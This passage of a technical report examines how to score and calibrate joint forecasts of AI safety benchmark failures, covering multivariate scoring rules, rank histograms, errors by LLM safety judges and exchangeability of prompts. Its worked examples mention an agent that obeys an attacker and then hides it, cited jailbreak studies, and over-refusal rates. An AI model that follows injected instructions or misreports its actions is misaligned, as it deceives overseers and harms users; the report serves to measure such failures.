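Ziel and Berk conclude that the relative change in a score is the wrong measure of its sensitivity. Adding 1 to every forecast's score would change all the percentages without affecting any comparison between forecasts.

They also revisited Scheuerer and Hamill's design, with two variables correlated at 0.71 and 256 outcomes, but adjusted six kinds of error so that each worsened the expected log score by the same amount. Under the energy score, the test result averaged about 3 to 8 standard errors for every kind of error. The Dawid-Sebastiani score did somewhat better, at 5 to 9, but it suits normal distributions particularly well. The variogram score did not detect an equal bias on both variables, as its formula implies.

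Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached the opposite conclusion from more realistic data. They fitted eight forecasting models to eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices. They treated each model in turn as the truth and simulated 5,000 outcomes from it on each of 50 to 82 dates, depending on the data set. With one model as the truth, they counted how often a wrong model scored better than the true one on a single outcome. This error rate was 31–32% for the variogram score with p = 0.5, 39–42% for the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and 50–54% for the variogram score with p = 2.

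An error rate on single outcomes is also an unreliable guide to power. In the two-metric example, a double failure occurs in only 5% of runs, so B beats A on the "both failures" Brier score in the other 95%. B still loses on average, and the test can detect this. The paper's other summary, an average ratio of wrong models' scores to the true model's, is also an unreliable guide to power. It was 1.23 for the energy score and 78.13 for the variogram score with p = 2, yet that variogram score was the least reliable of the four rules and sometimes preferred a wrong model even after 5,000 outcomes.

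Alexander and colleagues' results are better evidence against the energy score. When scores were averaged over samples of 100 outcomes, wrong models scored better than the true one more often under the energy score than under the variogram score with p = 0.5 or 1. So the energy score is probably adequate for two or three variables and weaker for eight. For severity ratings, p = 0.5 is a sensible starting point and the default in the R function *variogram_score_multivariate* from scoringutils.

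### Which errors each rule misses

The broadest test of these rules is *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023). They defined power as the probability that a paired test at the 5% level detects a wrong forecast, and measured how it depends on the number of variables d, the number of outcomes n and the number of samples m that represent each forecast. They studied the logarithmic score, the average CRPS over all variables, and the energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores. They tested these rules on 19 kinds of forecast error, of which eleven are in the marginal distributions, six in the correlations and two in the number of peaks.

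The study set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score, computed from the exact density, had 80% power to detect it with 30 outcomes. It then tested whether the other rules could match that power when the number of variables, d, ranged from 16 to 4,096. The table shows each rule's power at its best m, averaged over d. A rule that can't detect an error should have a power of about 5%.

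| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mean wrong | 74% | 76% | 43% | 37% |
| All means wrong by the same amount | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All standard deviations wrong | 45–52% | 61–62% | 78–80% | 31–64% |
| Skewness missed | 26% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| Correlations between all variables missed | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Correlations within separate pairs missed | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
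| One peak forecast where there are two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The logarithmic score was far better than any other rule at detecting errors in correlation. Of the other rules, the Dawid-Sebastiani score did best, but the correlated data were normally distributed, which favours it, and it failed on distributions with two peaks. The variogram score tended to do well where the CRPS and energy score did badly, and vice versa, which is another reason to pair it with a score for the marginals.

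More outcomes always increase power, while more forecast samples help only up to a limit. In detecting an error in the mean, the CRPS and energy score matched the logarithmic score with up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 outcomes instead of 30. To detect missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of outcomes.

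The averages in the table overstate how hard it is to tell forecasts apart for a small group of metrics. Marcotte and colleagues held the logarithmic score's power fixed, so the errors to be detected shrank as the number of variables grew. The missing correlation between all variables was 0.21 with 16 variables and 0.0012 with 4,096. In a separate experiment with 16 variables and 30 outcomes, every rule except the CRPS approached perfect power as the missing correlation grew. The Dawid-Sebastiani and variogram scores did so at smaller correlations than the energy score.

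Marcotte and colleagues also treated a forecasting model fitted to solar power data as the truth, with 9,864 variables, 30 outcomes and 100 samples. When they removed all the correlations, the CRPS had a power of 5%, while the energy and variogram scores had almost 100%. For the same change, the energy score had a power of 34% and the variogram score 30% on air pollution data, and 35% and 71% on electricity data. When they added a constant to every variable, the variogram score's power was 5% on all three data sets. These powers are somewhat too high, because they reused the same samples to build each forecast.

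The number of samples matters even with three metrics. In an example from Ziel and Berk, one of three variables, chosen at random, is much larger than the others. The energy score needed about 1,024 samples to reach its full power against three of the wrong forecasts, and even 16,384 may not have been enough for two others. The variogram score worked fairly well with 16 or 32 samples, although it can't detect every kind of error.

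When a rule relies on an estimated covariance matrix, the same forecaster's score also changes with the number of samples used to estimate it. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score for forecasts issued as multivariate normal distributions* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) examines this problem for the logarithmic score of a fitted normal distribution. With eight metrics, the inverse of the estimated matrix is on average 1.9 times too large for 20 samples and 1.1 times too large for 100. Competing forecasters should therefore submit the same number of samples.

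### Eight metrics instead of two

Adding metrics can make a wrong forecast easier or harder to detect. Suppose a developer adds six more yes/no metrics to the two-metric example, each failing independently in 10% of runs, and both forecasters predict these six correctly. Alternatively, suppose the eight metrics form four separate pairs like the original one, and B wrongly assumes independence within each pair. The formula gives these numbers of runs for 80% power, again with exactly stated forecasts:

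| Situation | Logarithmic | Variogram | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two metrics | 255 | 348 | 348 |
| Six more metrics, forecast correctly | 255 | 348 | 656 |
| Four pairs, all forecast as independent | 64 | 87 | 265 |

The six extra metrics contribute equally to A's and B's logarithmic and variogram scores, so they cancel out when the two are compared. They don't cancel under the energy score, because it uses the distance between runs, which is the square root of the number of metrics on which they differ. A difference in the original pair of metrics therefore adds less to the distance when the runs also differ on others. This shrinks the gap between A's and B's scores and makes it vary from run to run. B's score now exceeds A's by 0.14% instead of 1.2%, but that drop again overstates the loss of power, since the number of runs needed only doubles.

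With four wrong pairs, the logarithmic and variogram scores need a quarter as many runs as with one, because each run supplies four pieces of evidence. The energy score gains much less. Marcotte and colleagues likewise found that the variogram score detects missing correlations within pairs better than the energy score does. The logarithmic score still needs the fewest runs here, but it requires a probability for each of 256 combinations of results.

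If the developer can only get samples from the forecasters, the six extra metrics no longer cancel under the variogram score either, because the two sets of samples will differ by chance on those metrics. Only one of the score's 28 pairs of metrics distinguishes A from B.

### Failures that are rare

Suppose each of the original two failures occurs in 1% of runs instead of 10%, and half of each failure's occurrences still coincide with the other, so both occur in 0.5% of runs. A forecaster who assumes independence predicts both in 0.01% of runs. That forecast is too low by a factor of 50 instead of 5, but detecting the error takes about 1,610 runs with the logarithmic score and 2,550 with the energy or variogram score.

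The number of double failures matters more than the number of runs. On average, 1,610 runs contain 8 double failures, but the actual number could easily be 5 or 12. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when so few runs supply most of the evidence. SORRY-Bench's 450 prompts would be too few even if each could reveal both kinds of failure. Running every prompt four times would give 1,800 runs, but repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent.

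If each failure occurred in 0.01% of runs, which is the over-refusal rate Anthropic reported for Fable 5, the logarithmic score would need about 137,000 runs to tell the forecasts apart. A developer could reduce the number of runs by testing on prompts chosen to provoke failures, but the result would show which forecaster is better on those prompts, and the ranking could differ in ordinary use.

### When the unit is a whole model

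If the unit of evaluation is a whole model, each model supplies one outcome vector, however many prompts it answers. Suppose two benchmark scores follow a bell curve across models with correlation ρ, and a forecaster who gets the means and variances right assumes that they are independent. To detect this with 80% power, the logarithmic score needs about

24.7ρ² / (log(1 − ρ²))²

models. For eight separate pairs of variables with a correlation of 0.306, the formula gives 240 outcomes for one pair and 30 for all eight together, which matches the error size that Marcotte and colleagues used.

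| True correlation | Models needed to reject independence |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 250 |

The correlation of 0.89 that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would be easy to detect, although the formula is only approximate for so few models. With the 18 models that Wang and colleagues used for their agent benchmarks, a developer could detect only correlations of about 0.77 or more with 80% power. Even with 134 models, the correlation would have to be about 0.4 or more.

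Assuming that two benchmarks are independent is also an unusually bad forecast when they test nearly the same thing. If one forecaster predicts the true correlation of 0.89 and another predicts 0.7, it takes about 36 models to tell them apart. All these figures assume that the models are independent of each other, which models from one family are not. They also count only the models used to grade the forecasts, which must be separate from those used to estimate the correlation.

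## What calibration requires, and how safety judges disturb it

A developer can use a proper scoring rule to compare forecasters without first checking whether they are calibrated. The inequality that defines a proper rule covers every possible forecast, calibrated or not, and a forecaster whose probabilities don't match the observed frequencies gets a worse expected score.

Calibration matters once someone acts on the probabilities. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, write that any decision based on a probability forecast requires a calibrated one. Suppose human review costs $1 per run, and a run in which the agent obeys an attacker and then hides it costs $50 if nobody catches it. Forecast B treats these two failures as independent and predicts that both occur in 1% of runs. The expected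 loss without review is then $0.50 per run, so review seems not worth its cost. Both failures actually occur in 5% of runs, so the expected loss is $2.50 and review is worthwhile. B leads to the wrong decision even though its rate for each separate failure is correct. A miscalibrated forecast of 3% would have led to the right decision, so the requirement is slightly too strong, but the developer can't tell in advance which errors are harmless.

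### The three parts of an expected score

The expected value of a proper score has three parts:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the expected score of a forecaster who always announces the overall frequencies. Resolution measures how much the actual frequencies vary between occasions on which the forecaster says different things. Miscalibration measures how far her stated probabilities are from the frequencies on those occasions. For the Brier score, the three parts are

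q̄(1 − q̄) − E(q_p − q̄)² + E(p − q_p)²,

where q̄ is the overall failure rate and q_p is the failure rate on occasions when the forecaster says p.

In the earlier example of an agent that fails half the time on the tricky fifth of its tasks and never on the rest, three forecasters who predict one of the failures would get these scores:

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected Brier score |
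|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% on tricky tasks, 5% on the rest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 50% on tricky tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 |

The second forecaster is miscalibrated but still beats the first, who is perfectly calibrated and can't tell one task from another. A developer who notices the pattern in her mistake can easily fix it by reading her 80% as 50% and her 5% as 0%, which gives the third forecast.

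The same split works for joint forecasts under any proper rule, with the rule's divergence d in place of the squared differences:

S(Q̄, Q̄) − E d(Q̄, Q_P) + E d(P, Q_P).

Q̄ is the overall distribution of outcomes, and Q_P is their distribution when the forecast is P. The formula follows from the definition of the divergence. Forecasts A and B in the two-metric example are the same in every run, so neither has any resolution, and B's excess over A is entirely miscalibration.

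A developer needs many cases with the same forecast to estimate miscalibration directly. With one metric, she can group similar probabilities. A joint forecast for eight yes/no metrics is a list of 256 probabilities, and if the forecasts vary from task to task, two lists will rarely match. Statisticians therefore usually check joint forecasts one summary at a time.

### Rank histograms for outcome vectors

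For a single metric, the forecaster supplies, say, 19 simulated results for each run, and the developer ranks the actual result among them. If the actual and simulated results are exchangeable, the actual one is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so a histogram of its ranks over many runs is flat. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, a central hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are consistently too high or too low.

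Vectors have no natural order, so a pre-rank function first turns each vector, actual or simulated, into one number. Researchers have proposed many of these functions:

| Pre-rank | What it computes | What its histogram can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate rank | How many of the vectors are no larger on any metric | Almost everything when there are many metrics, because few vectors are comparable and most ranks are random |
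| Average rank | The vector's rank on each metric, averaged | Small errors in spread |
| Band depth | How close the vector is to the middle on each metric, averaged | Whether forecasts are too high or too low |
| Energy score | The score the forecast would get if this vector were the outcome | Which kind of error it has found |
| Mean of the entries | The vector's overall level | Most errors in spread and dependence |
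| Variance of the entries | How much the metrics differ from each other | Bias; it also confuses spread with dependence |
| Scaled variogram | Differences between neighbouring metrics, relative to that variance | Bias and errors in spread |
| Number above a threshold | How many metrics exceed a limit | Which metrics exceed it |

The last four are what Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, call simple pre-ranks, because the number depends only on the vector, not on the rest of the forecast. They tested seven pre-ranks on ten normally distributed variables, with 20 simulated vectors per forecast and 10,000 forecasts for each of six errors. The energy score detected miscalibration well, but its histogram had almost the same shape for every error. The simple pre-ranks were easier to interpret, so Allen and colleagues recommend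 using several together.

Such histograms can reveal errors that no check of single metrics would find. In one of Thorarinsdottir and colleagues' simulations, the forecasts were correct at each of five time points but had the wrong correlations between time points. The average-rank and band-depth histograms were U-shaped when the forecast correlations were too weak and humped when they were too strong. The average rank also detected standard deviations that were half or double the true value. In Allen and colleagues' study, it missed variances that were 15% too low or 25% too high, probably because these errors were smaller.

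### Counting failures

For yes/no safety metrics, the number of failures in a run is a natural pre-rank. In the two-metric example it exposes B, although B is calibrated on each metric separately:

| Failures in one run | Actual frequency | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 81% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 5% | 1% |

The average number of failures is 0.2 in both columns, so a developer who checked only the average would find nothing wrong.

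A rank histogram can hide the error too. Most runs tie with most of the simulated ones, and random tie-breaking spreads the runs without failures over the lowest 81% of ranks, those with one failure over the next 18%, and those with two over the top 1%. In a histogram with ten bars, the top bar then contains exactly 10% of the runs, as it should, because the surplus of double failures makes up for the shortage of single ones. Only the bar next to it looks wrong, at 6% instead of 10%. With a hundred bars, the top bar contains 5% of the runs instead of 1%. Comparing the counts directly is simpler. If the developer decides beforehand to reject B when at least four of 100 runs are double failures, she will reject it 2% of the time if B is right and 74% of the time if A is right.

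The count ignores which metric failed. Suppose a forecaster predicts an injection failure in 15% of runs and misreporting in 5%, with misreporting only ever happening alongside an injection failure. Both rates are wrong, but her forecast gives 0, 1 and 2 failures exactly the right probabilities. The developer therefore has to check each failure rate as well. (The scaled variogram is no help here, since with two metrics it has the same value whenever they differ and is undefined when they agree.)

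Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, propose a check that doesn't depend on the metrics' units. For each outcome y, H(y) is the forecast probability that every metric is no larger than in y. The check computes the forecast probability that H is no larger than its observed value. If the forecast is correct, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided ties are broken at random for yes/no metrics. If the forecast for each individual metric is calibrated, the check tests only the dependence between metrics. In the two-metric example it gives the same histogram as the count, since under B, H is 0.81 for no failure, 0.90 for one and 1 for two. It is more useful with many continuous metrics. In a simulation with 50 variables and correct marginals, it revealed wrong dependence that the multivariate rank, computed from eight simulated vectors, had trouble detecting.

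### Testing while the results come in

The tests above require the number of runs to be fixed in advance. A developer who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every run will raise a false alarm much more than 5% of the time. Allen and colleagues avoid this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecast is calibrated, so large values are evidence against the forecast.

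To test B, the developer can divide the probability that A gives to the observed count by the probability that B gives to it. This ratio is 1.05 for a run without failures, 0.56 for a run with one and 5 for a run with two. If B is right, the ratio averages exactly 1. She multiplies the ratios as the runs come in and rejects B at the 5% level as soon as the product reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If A is right, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.063 per run, which is B's excess logarithmic score, and the product takes somewhat more than 50 runs on average to reach 20.

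In practice she doesn't know A and has to estimate the alternative from earlier runs, which makes the test slower. But she can stop at any time, and she may notice problems that a histogram of all runs would hide. For example, forecasts that are too low before a software update and too high after it can produce a flat histogram overall.

### Scoring forecasts against a judge's verdicts

These methods all treat the recorded outcomes as correct, but on most safety benchmarks the outcomes are a judge model's verdicts. A proper rule then gives the best expected score to a forecaster who predicts those verdicts, even when they are wrong. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the failures and 5% of the safe runs. The judge will record failures in 5.9% of runs. A forecaster who gives the true rate of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0579, while one who gives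 5.9% has a better score of 0.0555.

For joint forecasts, a larger danger is that a judge grading several metrics can make the same mistake on all of them. Suppose an agent's two failures are independent, with a rate of 10% each, but in 5% of transcripts, chosen at random, the judge marks both as failures regardless of what happened. Perhaps the transcripts contain alarming words. The recorded failure rates are then 14.5%, and the recorded correlation is

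(0.0595 − 0.145²) / (0.145 × 0.855) = 0.31.

Forecast B describes this agent perfectly, and forecast A is wrong about it:

| Outcome of one run | What the agent does (forecast B) | What the judge records | Forecast A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 1% | 5.95% | 5% |
| Exactly one failure | 18% | 17.1% | 10% |
| No failure | 81% | 76.95% | 85% |

Compared with a perfect forecast of the judge's verdicts, B's expected logarithmic score is 0.058 worse and A's is only 0.026 worse. A developer using these verdicts would choose the wrong forecaster, and more runs would only make her more confident in the choice. B also fails every calibration check on the double failures, because the judge records six times as many as it predicts. (These are calculations for an invented judge, not measurements.)

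### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the harshest findings. The researchers used five methods to attack four open models with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, then had people label 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The researchers also tested four other judges on an even mix of harmful and harmless responses, and their accuracy was close to 50%.

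The sample contains only responses that had already triggered a judge. It leaves out the refusals that make up most of the data and are easy to grade, so it doesn't show that judges are right only half the time on a whole benchmark. But when failures are rare, cases like those in the sample determine the failure rate.

The same audit found that judges tend to be wrong on the same responses. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. A developer who replaces one judge with a majority vote may therefore gain little.

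Other studies differ on the direction of the errors. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two human experts on 270 responses and found 26 missed harms and 10 false alarms. The paper reports a 9.6% rate of missed harms, but that is a share of all responses. Its other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the safe ones. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the judge rated 150 of 300 responses unsafe, and people rated 136 unsafe. These totals are reassuringly similar, but similar totals can hide many errors that cancel out, which would still distort estimates of how often two failures coincide.

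A judge's error rate can depend on the system it is judging, which is the most worrying result for ranking variants. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 855 pairs of responses, one from an agent without memory of earlier conversations and one from an agent with it. Among responses that humans labeled safe, the judge flagged 35 of 772 without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with memory (16.5%). Memory raised the share of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points according to the human labels, but by 20 according to the judge.

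*MultiBreak* (2026) found similar variation between models. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well Llama Guard, a widely used judge, agreed with people. Kappa was 0.83 for responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for those from Qwen3-8B. Raw agreement was 93% and 79%, which makes the difference look much smaller.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, are more optimistic about comparisons. They had one model question another in eight Norwegian scenarios while a third graded the conversations, and they varied which model filled each role. The tested model explained the most variation in the scores (0.52), followed by the questioner (0.28) and the judge (0.25), on a scale where the shares need not add up to 1. They argue that much of the judge's influence disappears when a developer compares two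 models, because an overly strict judge would be strict with both. This works if the judge's errors are the same for both models, but they weren't for the agents with and without memory. Suppose one variant fails 10% of the time and another 8%, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 4.5% of the first variant's safe responses and 16.5% of the second's. The recorded failure rates are then 14% and 23%, so the safer variant looks worse.

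The size of the judge also matters. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, the smallest judge rated 44% of severe failures as minor or harmless, against about 10% for the two largest local judges. They compared the judges' ratings with a stronger model's, not with human ones, so these figures don't include any mistakes that all the judges share.

### The wording of the policy

A judge's verdict also depends on the written policy it applies. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a safety policy and records of agents' actions, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. Three people had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. The researchers also repeated each original request three times to measure how often verdicts changed when the request stayed the same.

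Merely moving the exceptions to the start of the policy changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than repetition did, 6.4% more of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 6.6% more of Gemini 3 Flash's. Half the items from one of the two benchmarks were deliberately ambiguous, which probably raised these rates, but the effect remained on the clear cases alone when all equivalent rewrites were combined. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so a forecaster needs to know which policy the judge will use.

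The larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after a repetition. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, mainly because 31% of its changes were on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. But its verdicts also changed 6.3% of the time when the policy stayed the same, so random variation may explain those changes. A forecaster can treat such variation as another source of uncertainty. Wording effects are more troublesome because one policy often covers several metrics, and an edit can shift all of them at once.

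### Correcting the outcomes

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a random subset of runs. The developer can then correct each forecaster's score as follows:

average of S(P, verdict) over all runs + average of [S(P, label) − S(P, verdict)] over the labelled runs.

If she chose the labelled runs at random, this sum has the same expected value as the score against human labels. Forecasters then do best by predicting what people would say, and the judge's verdicts serve only to reduce noise. The labelled subset has to include runs that the judge passed. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged responses, so they can correct for false alarms but not for missed harms. Even this partial correction moved one attack method from the highest success rate in a comparison to the lowest. That method generates up to 10,000 responses and keeps the one that a judge rates most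 likely to be harmful, which makes it very likely to select false alarms.

Human labels also have limits. In the two-metric example, double failures are so rare that 200 labelled runs would contain only about ten. Labellers also disagree, and the two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69.

Using a separate judge for each metric prevents one mistake from affecting every metric. In the invented example, the spurious correlation of 0.31 would fall to zero if two judges made the same number of errors independently. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that different judges often fail on the same responses. Independent errors also weaken real correlations. If the true correlation between the two failures is 0.44, and each judge wrongly records a failure in a random 5% of transcripts, the recorded correlation is 0.29.

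A third option is an error model, which describes how the judge turns actual outcomes into verdicts. For one metric, if the judge flags a share f of safe responses and misses a share m of harmful ones, then

true failure rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

For joint forecasts, the developer can apply the error model to the forecast instead. She predicts the verdicts the judge would produce if the forecast were true, then scores that prediction against the actual verdicts. In the shared-judge example, this makes B's excess zero and raises A's to 0.034, so B correctly ranks ahead of A.

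But the error model has to fit the variant. If a developer measured the judge's error rates in *Remembering More, Risking More* on the agent without memory and applied them to the agent with memory, she would estimate that 32% of its responses were unsafe, while the rate in the human labels is 21%. So she needs some human labels for every variant she compares. Weng and colleagues also propose that benchmarks publish a "Judge Card", which states how a judge responds to rewritten policies and which settings it used. Forecasters could use the card to understand the verdicts they are predicting, though it wouldn't correct them.

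### Why a benchmark failure rate is not a deployment failure rate

Even with perfect verdicts, a failure rate depends on the mix of prompts, and benchmark designers rarely choose that mix to match real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of yes/no results. They suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category of harm by the share of real queries that fall into it. In their illustration, the failure rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, the calculation gives:

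| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the results for the last two categories.) The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are similar, but the model would produce sexual content almost ten times as often as violent content.

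The reweighting preserves the ranking of models within a category, where every model's failure rate has the same multiplier. It can change the ranking on the total, although Yu and colleagues say that it preserves the ranking. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus has an average refusal rate of 85.1% and Llama 3 8B has 82.9%. With the WildChat shares, Opus would fail on about 2.0% of all queries and Llama on 1.4%, because Llama refuses more requests for sexual content. Llama's lower total doesn't make it safer, since the total counts a sexual story and instructions for an attack as equally bad. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat's users are not representative, and they present the figures as an illustration of scale.

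Reweighting affects joint forecasts too. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are tricky for the agent, and two failures each occur in 10% of benchmark runs and together in 5%. If only 2% of real tasks are tricky, each failure occurs in 1% of real runs and both occur in 0.5%. The correlation rises only from 0.44 to 0.49. But as in the earlier example of rare failures, the relative error from assuming independence grows, and the joint failure rate is underestimated by a factor of 50 instead of 5.

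The mix of tasks also determines whether a forecast stays calibrated. A constant forecast of 10% per metric is calibrated on this benchmark but ten times too high in real use. A forecaster who says 50% on tricky tasks and 0% on the rest is calibrated in both settings, as long as the agent fails on real tricky tasks as often as on the benchmark's tricky tasks.

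## What exchangeability requires of prompts, models and deployment

A scoring rule can be proper whether or not the outcomes are exchangeable. The inequality that defines propriety applies to one outcome at a time, so a forecaster who states the right distribution for every run gets the lowest expected total score even if no two runs are alike. Exchangeability matters when someone uses an average score to predict how a forecaster will do on new cases.

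Suppose an agent fails in 2% of runs before a software update and in 20% after it. One forecaster always predicts a 2% chance of failure, and another always predicts 20%. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.0324 before the update and worse by the same amount after it. The Brier score ranks the two correctly in both periods, but runs from the two periods are not exchangeable, so a developer who tested the forecasters before the update and relied on the result afterwards would trust the wrong one.

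A developer may need the assumption at three levels, and it can hold at one and fail at another:

| Level | What has to be exchangeable | What the developer can then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The tested prompts and new ones | Scores on the benchmark carry over to other prompts of the same kind |
| Models | The models already tested and the next one | A forecaster who did well on past models does well on the next |
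| Deployment | Test runs and runs in real use | Scores from testing carry over to the released model |

### Why exchangeable is weaker than independent

Suppose a developer thinks that an agent's failure rate is either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. She gives the first run a 10% chance of failing. If it fails, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the second run's chance of failing rises to 12.5%. Under her beliefs, the runs are not independent, but they are exchangeable, because a failure followed by a pass is as probable as a pass followed by a failure. If she treated the runs as independent with a known failure rate of 10%, no test result could change her forecast for the next run.

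The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that exchangeable yes/no sequences always have this structure, provided they could go on indefinitely. The probability of any particular sequence of n runs with k failures is

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The runs behave as if someone first picked an unknown failure rate θ from a distribution μ and then ran independent trials at that rate. The theorem extends to outcome vectors. In the two-metric example, the unknown quantity is the set of four probabilities, one for each combination of results. The two failures within a run can be dependent to any degree, because reordering the runs keeps each vector intact.

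Exchangeability is enough for some strong guarantees. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method in which a system answers each question several times and a person checks its most frequent answer on a random batch of 50 to 100 questions. This gives a "reliability level" for the system on that task. With 100 checked questions, the coverage guarantee is accurate to within 1/101, or about one percentage point, whatever mistakes the system tends to make. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but like all conformal methods it needs later questions to be exchangeable with the checked ones.

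### Prompts that share a template

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The average score on the tested questions then estimates the average over the super-population, and its standard error indicates how far off the estimate might be.

The usual standard error assumes that each question is a separate draw, but many benchmarks build their prompts from templates, for example by rewording one request ten times. A model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect,

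1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates of ten and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The benchmark then gives as precise an average as 1,000/3.7, or about 270, unrelated prompts.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller compared the two kinds of standard error on real results from Anthropic models. For MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the usual one. Squaring this gives a design effect of about 3.5, which implies a correlation of 0.28 between versions of a problem. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test, but 3.05 for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. DROP's questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones.

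The correct figure is called a clustered standard error. The developer subtracts the overall average from every result, adds up the differences within each template, and squares each template's total. She adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of prompts. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this and similar calculations for language model evaluations. To compare two forecasters, the developer uses the difference between their scores on each prompt in place of the results.

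The design effect depends on what an evaluator is averaging. Suppose an agent fails each metric half the time on a tricky fifth of its tasks and never fails on the rest, and she runs every task ten times. For the failure rate on one metric, two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.44, so the design effect is 5. For the difference in logarithmic score between forecasts A and B, the correlation is only 0.005 and the design effect is 1.05, because the average difference varies little between tricky tasks (0.12) and the others (0.05) compared with the variation from run to run. So 1,000 runs spread over 100 tasks estimate the failure rate only as precisely as 200 independent runs would, but they compare the two forecasts almost as precisely as 1,000 independent runs. The comparison would be less precise if one forecast did badly on particular tasks, so she has to calculate the correlation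 from her own data.

Repeated runs also have limited value when the number of prompts is fixed. In Miller's framework, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n

for n prompts with K runs each. More runs shrink only the second term. In his example, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a second run of every question cuts the variance by a third. Six runs cut it by 5/9, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

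A hierarchical model can improve the forecasts themselves, whereas a clustered standard error only corrects the developer's confidence in an average. The model gives each template its own failure rate, and these rates are assumed to come from a common distribution. Prompts then need to be exchangeable only within their template, and templates with each other. Suppose failures occur on 10% of prompts overall, but on five of the ten prompts from one template. With a within-template correlation of 0.3, the model predicts a failure rate of 42% for the next prompt from that template and 10% for a prompt from a new template. A forecaster who ignored the templates would predict about 10% for both.

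Both methods require the developer to know which prompts belong together, and neither can show that the templates resemble what users will ask. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) objects to super-populations because writing down a distribution does not make future conversations follow it. It argues that someone has to say which population a benchmark represents and why that population suits the intended use. Otherwise the benchmark average has no defensible interpretation, however carefully someone calculates its standard error.

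### Models from the same family

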